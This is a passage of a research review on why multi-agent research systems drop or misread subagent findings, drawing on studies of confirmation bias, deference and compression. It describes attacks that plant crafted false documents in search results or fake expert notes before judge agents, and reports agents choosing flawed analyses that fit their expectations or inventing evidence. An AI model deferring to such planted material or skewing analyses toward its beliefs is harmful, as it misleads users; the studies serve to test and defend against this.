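| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Found it but did not open it |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Opened it but still answered wrongly |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Opened it but still answered wrongly |
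| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Opened it but still answered wrongly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No detected effect |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No detected effect |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No detected effect |

The same suggestion therefore caused errors at different stages in different models, and three models resisted it. (Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.) The two GPT models failed mostly because their searches stopped returning the right documents. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14% without the suggestion. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name tended to return documents about the wrong person. Luna may have been repeating the user's words rather than looking for evidence to support the suggestion.

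MiniMax usually opened the counter-evidence. In 45% of the runs where it did, its answer was still wrong and mentioned the author the user had suggested, compared with 23% when the user made no suggestion.

Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This had little effect, and the only statistically detectable change was a gain in accuracy for GLM-5. The agents had no grounds for a guess about fictional people, so they may not have held it firmly. Still, a lead agent's mistaken assumption reaches a subagent much as the user's suggestion did, inside the instructions, where it could do more harm than if the lead agent ran the search itself.

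Agents can also narrow a search without any outside suggestion. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested single agents on hard web-research questions and traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries were based on information the model had produced in its own reasoning rather than retrieved. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the agent used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Some of this is unavoidable, since an agent has to propose candidates before it can check them, and a useful document may not look useful at first.

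### Choosing searches that cannot prove you wrong

A lead agent also decides where its subagents look, and it can send them where they are unlikely to find evidence against what it believes. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in people in 1960. He showed them the numbers 2-4-6, said they fitted a hidden rule, and let them test other sets of three. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might test 8-10-12 and get a yes. Only a set that breaks the guess, such as 1-2-3, can reveal that the rule is any three rising numbers.

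Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave versions of this task to language models in eleven set-ups, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. Each played 80 games of up to 45 turns. All eleven tested more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that didn't, with 0.14 to 0.72 non-fitting sets for every fitting one. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that tried harder to disprove their guesses tended to succeed more often.

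That correlation doesn't prove that the habit causes the failures. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of guess-breaking tests to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the guess also isn't always biased, because it can come back "no" and prove the guess wrong if the true rule is narrower.

A lead agent that expects no recall of the pressure cooker could send all its subagents to search shops, forums and the maker's product pages. Each would probably find no mention of a recall even if one existed. A search of the regulator's database is the most likely to turn up evidence against the lead agent's belief, so it is more informative than the other three searches together.

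### When a belief decides which reports count

In the clearest case of a lead agent favouring its own belief over a subagent's report, it rejected the correct release year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016. Both agents used gpt-oss-120b. The model got 26% of the older release years right from memory and 74% with search, so its memory was a poor reason to overrule a subagent that could search the web.

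Such cases were rare. Stojanovska and colleagues had a judge model classify the lead agents' reactions, and by its count the lead agents challenged 0.3% of correct answers about older facts and 0.2% of correct answers about recent ones. Across all answers, the rates were 2.6% and 3.2%, so most challenges must have been to wrong answers. All these rates include cases in which the lead agent expressed doubt but used the answer anyway.

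The judge model could only classify what the lead agent wrote immediately after receiving the reports. If a lead agent ignored an answer without comment, the judge would have recorded no reaction, so lead agents may have disregarded answers more often than the result shows. The questions also had short factual answers, which are harder to pass over than one sentence in a long report. Still, the result is strong evidence that lead agents don't routinely argue with their subagents.

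Lead agents repeated a task more often than they argued with the answer. They sent the same task out again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about recent facts. The rates for all answers, right or wrong, were almost the same, at 6.6% and 8.6%, so a repeated task was hardly a sign that the first answer was wrong. GPT-5 repeated tasks most often, including up to 54% of those on older GDP figures. A second answer may confirm a correct first one or replace it with a mistake, and the rates don't show which happened more often.

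It isn't always wrong for a lead agent to let its beliefs influence how it reads a report. *Position* (2026) proposes that lead agents follow Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence according to how reliable the evidence is. In its simplest form,

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the lead agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a recall, or odds of 1 to 9, and a subagent then quotes a regulator's notice with a model number and dates. If such a report is 50 times as likely when there is a recall, the odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. If the subagent had found only a vague forum post, with a ratio of 3, the probability would rise to 25%. The lead agent could reasonably remain doubtful in that case,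 though it should still check.

### Agents that give up correct beliefs

Some agents have the opposite problem and abandon correct beliefs too easily. One *LiveBrowseComp* test removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working. The six models found the right answer in at least one of four attempts for 6.2% of questions on average, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory without searching. An agent that stuck to its beliefs would have kept the correct answers it already had.

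Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found a similar weakness in agents that judge other agents' work. These judges can run code, query databases and inspect files before they give a verdict. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it.

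In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the agent because the expert had supposedly found the work incomplete. A panel of models classified the overturned verdicts and attributed 67% of one Claude judge's and 75% of the other's to this kind of deference. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking early or invented evidence. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

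The study shows that an agent can gather decisive evidence, state the right conclusion and then set it aside. For example, a subagent told that an expert has ruled out a recall might find the recall notice and still report that there was none. The judges had not formed their beliefs themselves, so the study doesn't show that a lead agent will defend its own opinion.

An agent may also raise the right objection to its own conclusion and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a single research agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that tested a hypothesis on data it had generated and declared the hypothesis false because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. In its discussion, the agent asked whether its data might be harder than real data, which was the correct explanation. It then rejected that explanation with three arguments that didn't address it, even though models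 had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data.

Lead agents don't always act on better information when they have it. In the safety tests in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), lead agents that consulted all four of their subagents had a safer response available in 84.0% of tasks, but that response decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

### When a belief ends the search

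A lead agent that believes it already knows the answer may not delegate the question at all, which leaves no subagent findings to lose. When delegation was optional, the lead agents in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment answered 21% of items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 as the release year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* and credited the book to the wrong author. When the same model had to delegate the question, it got the correct year, 2018.

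An agent's beliefs can also determine how thoroughly it checks a result. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) had four agents, each working alone, analyse 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Every run used the same data, but the exposure was labelled as alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others. When asked beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol as the more likely cause. The data contained a real harmful effect that a sound analysis revealed, but agents could make it look smaller or disappear by adjusting for things measured after the exposure, such as follow-up visits.

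Yang counted how many more commands each agent ran after first carrying out the sound analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.1 more when the label was alcohol, which made the result match its expectations, and 4.5 more when the label was vaccination. It then chose a flawed analysis as its final answer in 66% of the vaccination runs, compared with 6% of the alcohol runs. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also ran more additional commands under the vaccination label. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about five more commands under either label and never chose a flawed analysis.

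An agent that expects vaccines to be safe has good reason to look again at a result that suggests otherwise. To test whether this was the only reason for the agents' behaviour, Yang reversed the data so that the exposure was harmless and the flawed analysis made it look harmful. Three of the four agents now worked longer on alcohol, where the sound result was the surprising one, though the differences were small. GLM-5.2 chose the flawed analysis in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. The switch is easier to explain if some agents judged the method partly by its result than if they had fixed views about which analysis suits each topic.

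A lead agent with the same tendency would immediately accept three reports of "no recall" but question the one that found a recall notice. The extra questions might do no harm, since another subagent could confirm the notice. The greater danger is that nobody would check the three reports that matched the lead agent's expectations.

An agent may stop searching at the wrong time for reasons other than a belief about the answer. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass, which may reflect low effort rather than a prior view. Small models tested in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) stopped too late. They kept querying a source that was returning nothing useful, and when they knew they had a limit of eight actions, they gave most of their answers on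 the eighth. With a limit of 16, they moved their answers to the sixteenth action and were no more successful.

Earlier searches can also keep an agent on a failing strategy. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy than after an equally long record of neutral searches. For seven of the eight, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, but Qwen3-Next's rate of switching fell from 87% to 23.5%. Describing the work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. A lead agent that passes on its notes from a failed search could therefore make a new subagent more likely to stick with the same failed strategy.

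### How far instructions help

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the prompts. The first told subagents to report any web page they could not open. On recent GDP questions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation and from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still far below the 0.89 it scored alone. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.62 under optional delegation and from 0.73 to 0.64 under forced delegation. There were only 30 prompts, each covering four countries, so chance could account for some of both the gains and the losses.

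The other instruction, not to repeat a search in different words, made little difference. On the book questions, the share of follow-up searches that repeated the previous one fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Neither instruction dealt with wrong assumptions in the task or misplaced distrust of a report. The researchers doubted that simple rules could fix these problems, since a lead agent that accepted every report would also accept the wrong ones.

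Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis had larger effects, but not always good ones. In Xiao and Yu's tests, this instruction raised accuracy after a wrong suggestion by 40 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. GLM-5 opened hardly any more counter-evidence than before, so it must have made better use of what it read. MiniMax opened more and became 10.5 points less accurate. A lead agent that checked only whether its subagents had opened sources on both sides would have missed both GLM-5's gain and MiniMax's loss.

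In the number game, Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two techniques that help people. In one, the player constructs a test that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. In the other, the player proposes two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Together, the techniques raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups that reason before answering, with mixed results in the other five. The researchers also trained models on examples of the first technique. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way got better at correcting its own mistakes in competition mathematics, solving 60% of one set of problems within six attempts, up from 33%. The gains for a 32-billion-parameter model were too small to be statistically significant.

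Warning a model against outside opinions can also make it reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues added one line telling a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, a note giving the opposite verdict overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but such a note also corrected only 12% of the judge's mistakes instead of 30%. A lead agent told to distrust its subagents' conclusions could likewise dismiss some of the reports that would have corrected it.

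Developers can also use a separate program, or conditions set in advance, to determine when an agent may stop. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, a separate program rejected the agent's attempt to finish when its best result was barely distinguishable from the baseline. Rewording the prompt had not been enough, because the agent still approved its own work. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a multi-agent research system that sets the conditions for finishing each step before the step begins. For the pressure cooker, the condition could be that a subagent has searched the regulator's own database for the exact model number. Three reports of "nothing found" from other sites would not meet that condition, even if they matched what the lead agent expected.

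## Is the loss caused by short reports or by how the lead agent reads them?

If the final answer omits the recall notice, the subagent may have cut the notice to keep its report short, or the lead agent may have received it but not used it. One way to tell is to give the lead agent access to everything its subagents saw. Its answers should become nearly as good as the best of what the subagents found if short reports caused the loss, but should barely improve if the cause was poor reading.

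Because of context rot, a fair test has to let the lead agent consult the full record without loading all of it into its context.

### Searching the full record

Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. They ran a research agent eight times on the same question and gave the eight trajectories to another agent, AggAgent, to produce one answer. A lead agent, by contrast, merges reports on different parts of a task.

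AggAgent starts with the question and a few statistics about each trajectory, such as its number of steps. It has tools to view all eight final answers, search a trajectory for keywords, and read a chosen section of a trajectory in full. It usually reads the answers once, looks for disagreements, searches by keyword for the evidence behind them, and then writes its own answer.

Lee and colleagues also had the same model merge the attempts from less information, either the final answers alone or summaries of the trajectories. The table shows average scores on four web search tests with short answers and on two tests that require long written responses. The last row shows the score from always picking the best of the eight attempts.

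| What the merging model could see | Search, GLM-4.7-Flash | Search, Qwen3.5-122B | Search, MiniMax-M2.5 | Long reports, GLM | Long reports, Qwen | Long reports, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt, no merging) | 33.5 | 46.9 | 53.6 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| Eight final answers | 50.7 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 26.3 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| Eight summaries | 52.0 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 19.5 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
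| Eight searchable trajectories (AggAgent) | 53.5 | 64.4 | 68.5 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Best of the eight attempts | 61.4 | 72.6 | 76.7 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 44.4 |

Majority voting works on only three of the six tests, those with a single short answer per question. On those three, AggAgent beat voting by 8.6 to 15.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of that advantage didn't require the trajectories, since a model that was given only the eight final answers beat voting by 6.2 to 12.8 points.

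On the search tests, AggAgent scored 1.5 to 2.0 points more than the model that merged summaries, which closed 16% to 19% of the gap between merged summaries and the best attempt. Short summaries therefore explain little of the loss on these questions. Poor reading may not explain all the rest, because an attempt can reach the right answer by guessing, and then its trajectory contains no evidence that would persuade a careful reader.

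The long reports fit the other explanation better. Here AggAgent gained 6.3 to 17.1 points over merged summaries, which closed 40% to 66% of the gap. But a summary replaces an attempt's finished report, while AggAgent can read that report in full. AggAgent gained 2.0 to 10.4 points over a model that also saw all eight finished reports. AggAgent's instructions for these tests also asked for a long report, while the other methods used a prompt from earlier work, which may explain part of the difference.

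When Lee and colleagues hid the attempts' written reasoning from AggAgent, its average score over all six tests fell by 2.8 points for GLM and 1.3 for Qwen, and barely fell for MiniMax. Most of what it needed was in the search results and web pages. A subagent with limited space should probably quote its sources rather than explain its reasoning.

In the other experiment, a program searched the trajectories once and filled the merging model's context with the best-matching passages, alongside the eight final answers. Qwen scored between 51.3 and 52.1, slightly below the 52.8 it got from the final answers alone. It scored 55.8 with AggAgent's tools, which let it choose what to look up. The one-time search helped GLM and MiniMax, but less than AggAgent did.

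### Evidence that AggAgent had and misused

Lee and colleagues also read the cases in which at least one of MiniMax's attempts was right but AggAgent still answered wrongly. They sorted these failures into four types:

- AggAgent never retrieved the decisive passage.
- It retrieved the passage but misread or ignored it.
- A plausible but wrong attempt misled it.
- It had correct pieces of evidence but did not combine them.

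Misread or ignored evidence was the most common type of failure on the two tests with more than a few failures. It accounted for 13 of 19 failures (68.4%) on HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 57.7% of a reported 45 failures on DeepSearchQA, where the agent must find every item on a list.

However, the DeepSearchQA row contains an error. Its percentages add up to 99.5%, and three of the four match whole numbers of cases out of 26 (15, 3 and 5) but not out of 45. The scores also suggest 26 failures, since at least one attempt was right on 124 of the 150 questions and AggAgent was right on 98. For each of the other three search tests, the same subtraction gives exactly the number of failures in the table.

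If 26 is correct, the four search tests produced 50 failures. AggAgent misread or ignored the evidence in 30 of them, failed to combine it in nine, followed a wrong attempt in six and never retrieved it in five. This is the clearest support for the view that the loss comes from how the lead agent reads reports, though it comes from one model and the labels don't separate misreading from ignoring. The labels also don't measure how much is lost when reports are short, because AggAgent had access to all the material, uncut.

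Having a stronger model merge the attempts raised scores only slightly. MiniMax working alone scores 14 points more than GLM, but when it merged GLM's attempts, the average over six tests was 48.6, compared with 47.9 when GLM merged its own. On one test, MiniMax got 109 of 150 questions right, although at least one of the eight attempts was right on only 108, so it must have reached at least one correct answer that none of the attempts had given.

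### The same mistake without a handoff

If a single agent, which works without subagent reports, also fails to use what it finds, better reports alone won't solve the problem.

In *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 1,243 failed web searches by eight models, each working alone, and marked the earliest decisive mistake in each search. In 25.0% of the failures, the text the agent had retrieved contained the correct answer word for word. In 83% of those cases, the agent had already retrieved the answer by the time it made the decisive mistake.

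The annotators attributed only 22.8% of the failures to the agent never looking for or opening the necessary evidence. In the other 77.2%, the main mistake was in how the agent processed what it had. The most common type, at 27.2% of all failures, was "candidate mismanagement", in which the agent keeps poor track of the possible answers it has found. It might settle on the first one that fits some of the clues, drop a good one without a proper comparison, or stick to its choice after stronger evidence appears. For example, an agent might find an old recall of another cooker by the same maker, later open the notice for the right model, and still report the old recall.

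The 77.2% includes cases where the agent relied on a search snippet and never opened the original source, which a reader could reasonably call a retrieval failure. It is therefore not the share of failures in which the agent had the answer and overlooked it. Liang and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of their initial 1,674 failures, including some where the search tool returned nothing or the pages would not open, which makes retrieval look less important than it was. Even the 25.0% is approximate, because a year or a name can appear in a page without any sign that it answers the question, and an answer that the agent has to calculate may appear nowhere.

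Among agents that made few tool calls, 29% to 33% of failures came from not looking in the right place, compared with 16% to 19% among the heaviest searchers. More than half of the heavy searchers' failures came from mismanaging candidates or ignoring a condition in the question. With only eight agents, other differences between the models could explain the difference in failures. But a lead agent that sends out more subagents may face the same problem, since it gets more candidates to keep track of along with more evidence.

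Liang and colleagues also built a system for diagnosing failed searches that resembles a lead agent with three subagents. Three instances of a model each write a report on where a search went wrong, and a fourth decides between them. The fourth instance receives the full trajectory, an outline of the search, and short excerpts from around each disputed step. With GPT-5.5 in every role, it found the exact step in 147 of 300 cases. Without the outline and excerpts it found 134, although everything in them was still in the trajectory. A majority vote on the three reports found 133. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but they suggest that a model with all the evidence in context can still benefit from being directed to the disputed part.

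### When a short report misleads

A short report can cause a reading failure if it leaves out what the lead agent needs to judge it. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose lead agent never sees the document it has to answer questions about. The system cuts the document into pieces of up to 4,096 tokens and assigns a subagent to each. The lead agent sends every subagent the same query, and each returns an exact quotation with a short answer, or just the word "Unknown". The lead agent can then send more queries, up to 12 turns in total.

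In one run, the question was who married Princess Elene of Georgia. A first query found that she was the daughter of Heraclius II and the mother of Solomon II of Imereti. The lead agent then asked about her husband and received two useful-looking reports. One quoted a passage saying that Solomon II was the son of Prince Archil and his wife Helene, daughter of Heraclius II. Helene is another form of Elene, so the answer was Archil. The other quoted the sentence "Her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark," which was about a different woman, Grand Duchess Elena Vladimirovna of Russia. The lead agent chose Nicholas because that report answered the question directly.

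Both explanations apply here. The lead agent received the evidence for Archil but failed to connect it with the information it already had about Elene's father and son. The incorrect report was also too short, because its quotation didn't show who "her" was. One more sentence from the source might have exposed the mistake.

In another run, the question was which French ace pilot and adventurer flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*. One subagent named François Coli, two named both Coli and Charles Nungesser, and a fourth named the painter Jean Metzinger. The fourth subagent's quotation began by describing *L'Oiseau bleu* as a large oil painting. The lead agent did not pursue Metzinger and then sent out one query about each pilot. A subagent returned a passage that called Nungesser "a French ace pilot", while the passages on Coli described him as a navigator, so the lead agent correctly chose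 Nungesser.

The reports in this run were as short as those about Princess Elene. The lead agent did better because one quotation made its subject clear and because the agent asked again before choosing. Li and colleagues call failures like the one in the Elene run occasional but give no rate. The two runs also used different lead agents, a 4-billion-parameter model in the Elene run and a 9-billion-parameter model in this one.

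Results also improved when Li and colleagues trained only the lead agent and left the subagents and their report format unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, average accuracy rose from 74.4% to 84.6% for the smaller lead agent and from 76.2% to 86.8% for the larger one. At least ten points of the earlier loss were therefore due to the lead agent. The training may have taught it to ask better questions as well as to read the answers better, and the scores don't separate the two.

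### Shortening reports on purpose

Some developers make the reports even shorter. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a separate monitoring agent, SupervisorAgent, to an existing multi-agent system. When a subagent finishes, SupervisorAgent rewrites its report, and the lead agent receives only the rewritten version.

In one example, the task was to identify the brand of dog harnesses in a photograph and find which meat a story on the brand's website mentioned. SupervisorAgent cut the subagent's report by 97%, from a length of 47,902 to 1,438. The shortened report still contained the answer, bacon, and the passage it came from.

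On GAIA, a question-answering test for general-purpose assistants, the system used 29.68% fewer tokens with SupervisorAgent, including the tokens SupervisorAgent itself used. Accuracy stayed at 50.91%. SupervisorAgent also corrects errors and redirects stuck agents, so Lin and colleagues switched off the rewriting to measure its effect. The token reduction fell to 15.96%, and accuracy fell to 49.70%, a difference of about two questions. Rewriting therefore accounted for almost half of the reduction and did no visible harm to accuracy.

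This is indirect evidence against the idea that short reports are harmful in themselves. The same step also shortens any search result or other tool output longer than 3,000 characters, and Lin and colleagues did not test the rewriting of reports separately. GAIA questions also have one short answer, which is easy to keep, so a report that kept only "bacon" would have scored as well as a complete one.

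The results on other tests were mixed. With SupervisorAgent, scores rose slightly on two of them and by two questions out of 30 on a mathematics competition. They fell from 85.68% to 84.43% on a programming test and from 81.08 to 79.80 on a reading test. Lin and colleagues think overcompression sometimes caused such drops, and warn that SupervisorAgent can omit or invent details when it condenses very long texts. They also found that removing apparent clutter could hurt. For example, without the notice that a page has been cut off, an agent may not know there is more to read.

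### What full access costs

Loading every trajectory would use a lot of context. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, trajectories averaged about 12,000 to 72,000 tokens, depending on the model and the test. Eight of them would need between 97,000 and 576,000 tokens, but the models' context was limited to 128,000. Today's million-token windows could hold all eight, but models read such long inputs less accurately.

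In the PARSER experiments, whether a small model did better with short reports or the full text depended on the document's length. Li and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model that read the whole document with the same model as an untrained lead agent that received only short reports. On HotpotQA, reading the whole document was better at 7,000 tokens, scoring 80.5% against 72.9%. The two were about equal at 112,000 tokens, with 74.2% for the whole document and 76.0% for short reports. At 224,000 tokens, short reports were clearly better, scoring 74.0% against 60.9%.

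A larger model lost much less accuracy as the input grew. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a million-token window, went from 82.0% at 7,000 tokens to 78.9% at 896,000. On a second set of questions, it fell from 90.6% to 80.5%. A strong lead agent might therefore read several full trajectories with a modest loss of accuracy, though every token would still cost money.

Searching the trajectories is cheaper than summarising them. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of running eight attempts, while writing and merging summaries added 41%, because a model had to read each trajectory in full to summarise it. If subagents already write their results to files, a developer could give the lead agent similar tools for searching those files. This would be a larger change than asking subagents to list the pages they could not open, but it would let the lead agent check a quotation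 such as the one about Prince Nicholas.

For questions with short answers, poor use of the evidence looks like the larger problem. AggAgent gained little from full access, and in most of its remaining failures it had already retrieved the decisive evidence. For long reports, compression seems to matter more, but how much of the loss it causes is uncertain because the instructions also differed. None of these studies tracked individual findings from subagents with separate assignments. Short reports could do more damage in that setting. AggAgent's eight attempts all tried to answer the same question, so a decisive fact usually appeared in at least one final answer, and AggAgent could use disagreements between answers to decide where to look. When a subagent misjudges the recall notice and all four reports agree, the lead agent has no disagreement to investigate.

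## When is it right to leave a lone finding out?

A lead agent is often right to leave out a lone finding. When one subagent contradicts three others, the lone subagent is usually more likely to be mistaken. And if the lead agent passed on everything its subagents found, the user would have to read several reports instead of one answer.

A lead agent can omit a lone finding, mention it with its source and the reason for doubt, or adopt it as part of its own conclusion. In the pressure-cooker example, the lead agent could leave out the recall notice, report that the regulator lists a recall for a model whose number has one extra letter, or tell the user that the maker has recalled the cooker. A finding that is too doubtful to adopt may still be worth mentioning.

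### Which conflicts deserve a mention

The right choice depends partly on why the sources disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, ran 458 questions through Google Search and had annotators label the disagreements among the results. If a source is wrong, the answer should omit it. For example, one page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but that was when the last episode aired. The season began on 4 April, and an answer that gives both dates is worse than one that gives only 4 April.

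If a source is out of date, the answer should use the newest figure and may mention older ones. If researchers disagree, for instance about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, the answer should describe both sides without choosing one. Some apparent conflicts disappear when the answer combines the sources. For example, the largest airport by area is in Saudi Arabia and the busiest by passengers is in Atlanta, so both can be correct answers to "Who has the biggest airport?"

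The annotators attributed only five of the 458 cases to misinformation. The researchers had picked questions likely to produce conflicts, so this share isn't representative of ordinary questions, but it suggests that a dissenting web page is often outdated or about something slightly different. The labels don't cover errors that arise when a subagent misreads an accurate page.

Models made both kinds of mistake, omitting views and hedging unnecessarily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, handled only 36.2% of the questions with conflicting opinions as intended. It tended to give only one view or heavily favour one. When the sources agreed or differed only in age, it typically erred by hedging or listing extra answers. Having the model first identify the type of conflict raised that score from 36.2% to 73.3%, but slightly lowered its score on questions without a conflict. The models date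 from 2024 and 2025, and each worked alone.

### How often the outvoted agent is right

In *Minority Sentinel*, three small models from different companies answered 1,754 test questions independently and then discussed them for two rounds. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions (39.1%), and the outvoted agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%). A lead agent that always adopted the outvoted agent's answer would have corrected 175 answers and spoiled 511, which the study reports as a loss of 19.16 percentage points of accuracy.

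That calculation assumes the majority was right whenever the minority was wrong. But if two agents answer A, one answers B and the correct answer is C, switching from A to B still leaves the answer wrong.

The overall results limit how often this can have happened. Majority voting got 74.3% of all the questions right, or about 1,303. Even if it was right on all 1,068 questions without a split, it must also have been right on at least 235 of the splits. Always switching would then correct 175 answers and make at least 235 correct answers wrong, a net loss of at least 60 answers, or 3.4 points. The loss could be as large as 19.2 points.

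All three agents may have been wrong in up to 276 of the 686 splits, so rejecting a lone report doesn't mean the other reports are true. Even if the fourth subagent had misread a notice about another model, the maker might still have recalled this one in a notice that none of the subagents found.

Overturning the majority selectively worked better than either fixed rule. *Minority Sentinel* uses a small statistical classifier, not a language model, to decide when to switch to the outvoted agent's answer. Its inputs are 22 features of the discussion, such as how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the outvoted agent brought in new arguments. It switches only if the estimated probability that the outvoted agent is right exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 60% to 94% across the six sets of questions. Of its 48 switches, 39 (81.2%) were correct, and the switches raised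 overall accuracy by 1.71 points. Because it switched so selectively, it missed 136 of the 175 correct minority answers.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, recovered 70 correct minority answers but made 94 wrong switches, which the study reports as a loss of 1.37 points. That figure seems to rest on the same assumption that the majority was right in all 94 cases. If the majority was also wrong in at least 24 of them, the judge did no net harm. The classifier's gain may be somewhat overstated too, because the researchers chose each threshold using the questions on which they measured the gain. With a single threshold for all six sets, the best gain was 1.08 points.

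If subagents never talk to each other, the lead agent has no discussion to analyse and has to judge the evidence in their reports, much as AgentAuditor compares arguments. The 25.5% figure doesn't apply directly to subagents either, because the three models all answered the same question, while subagents usually have separate assignments.

### When one false source is enough

Telling lead agents to trust lone findings more would be risky, because research agents already accept single false sources too easily. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes credible-looking documents in support of a false conclusion. In one example, the documents claimed that a nonexistent keyword in the chemistry program Gaussian 23 solved a modelling problem and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it.

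The researchers added such documents to the search results of DeerFlow and WebThinker, another open-source deep-research system. They ran each system with three models on 100 research tasks. A final report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it. No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one document was added.

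Timing made a large difference. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when up to three documents appeared in the first search results and 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. It peaked at 85.5% when the researchers added them after the last search, just before synthesis. A document added at that point goes straight into the writing, with no later searches that might contradict it or push it aside.

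In the middle condition, the documents appeared only if they matched a later search, so they may never have appeared in some runs. This may also explain part of the gap between 44.2% and 85.5%. It doesn't explain the 40.5%, because the researchers placed those documents directly in the first results.

Subagents' reports reach a lead agent at a similarly late point. Once the lead agent has stopped delegating, a false claim in a report will go untested unless the lead agent decides to check it. The experiment's 85.5% shows how little protection the writing step offers. It doesn't estimate how often lead agents adopt false reports, because the experiment planted web documents rather than subagents' reports.

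The models could spot the false documents. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search had each identified as false when asked to check them, and three of those five models also ran the research systems. Adding an instruction to verify every claim that mattered to the conclusion lowered DeerFlow's adoption rates from 60–76% to 37–57%.

A direct false statement can outweigh several true records. In each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent can work out the answer from either of two sets of records, but no record states it outright. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine certificates, delivery schedules and arrival times to work out that the answer is Brindle Components. The researchers then added one document, a trade review that named the wrong supplier.

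Adding one such document per task cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70% to 22% in a research framework called MiroFlow. In a simpler framework, its accuracy fell by 66 points, and that of three other strong models fell by 70 to 88. GPT-5.4 also searched less there, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. But when it received all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. It could resolve the conflict but often stopped searching before collecting enough evidence.

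How directly a lone finding answers the question may explain why agents overlook some but adopted the ones in these results. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12, even with the false document present. The quotation about Prince Nicholas likewise answered the question more directly than the evidence for Princess Elene's real husband did. A lead agent could therefore pass over a recall notice buried in the fourth report and still adopt another subagent's confident statement that the maker "has not recalled this model". An instruction to give lone findings more weight could help with the notice but make the lead agent more likely to adopt the confident statement.

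### Why an answer cannot include everything

Mentioning every doubtful finding would protect against both mistakes, but the user would have to do the lead agent's work. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) cites research showing that too much information, even when correct, increases mental effort and makes decisions less efficient.

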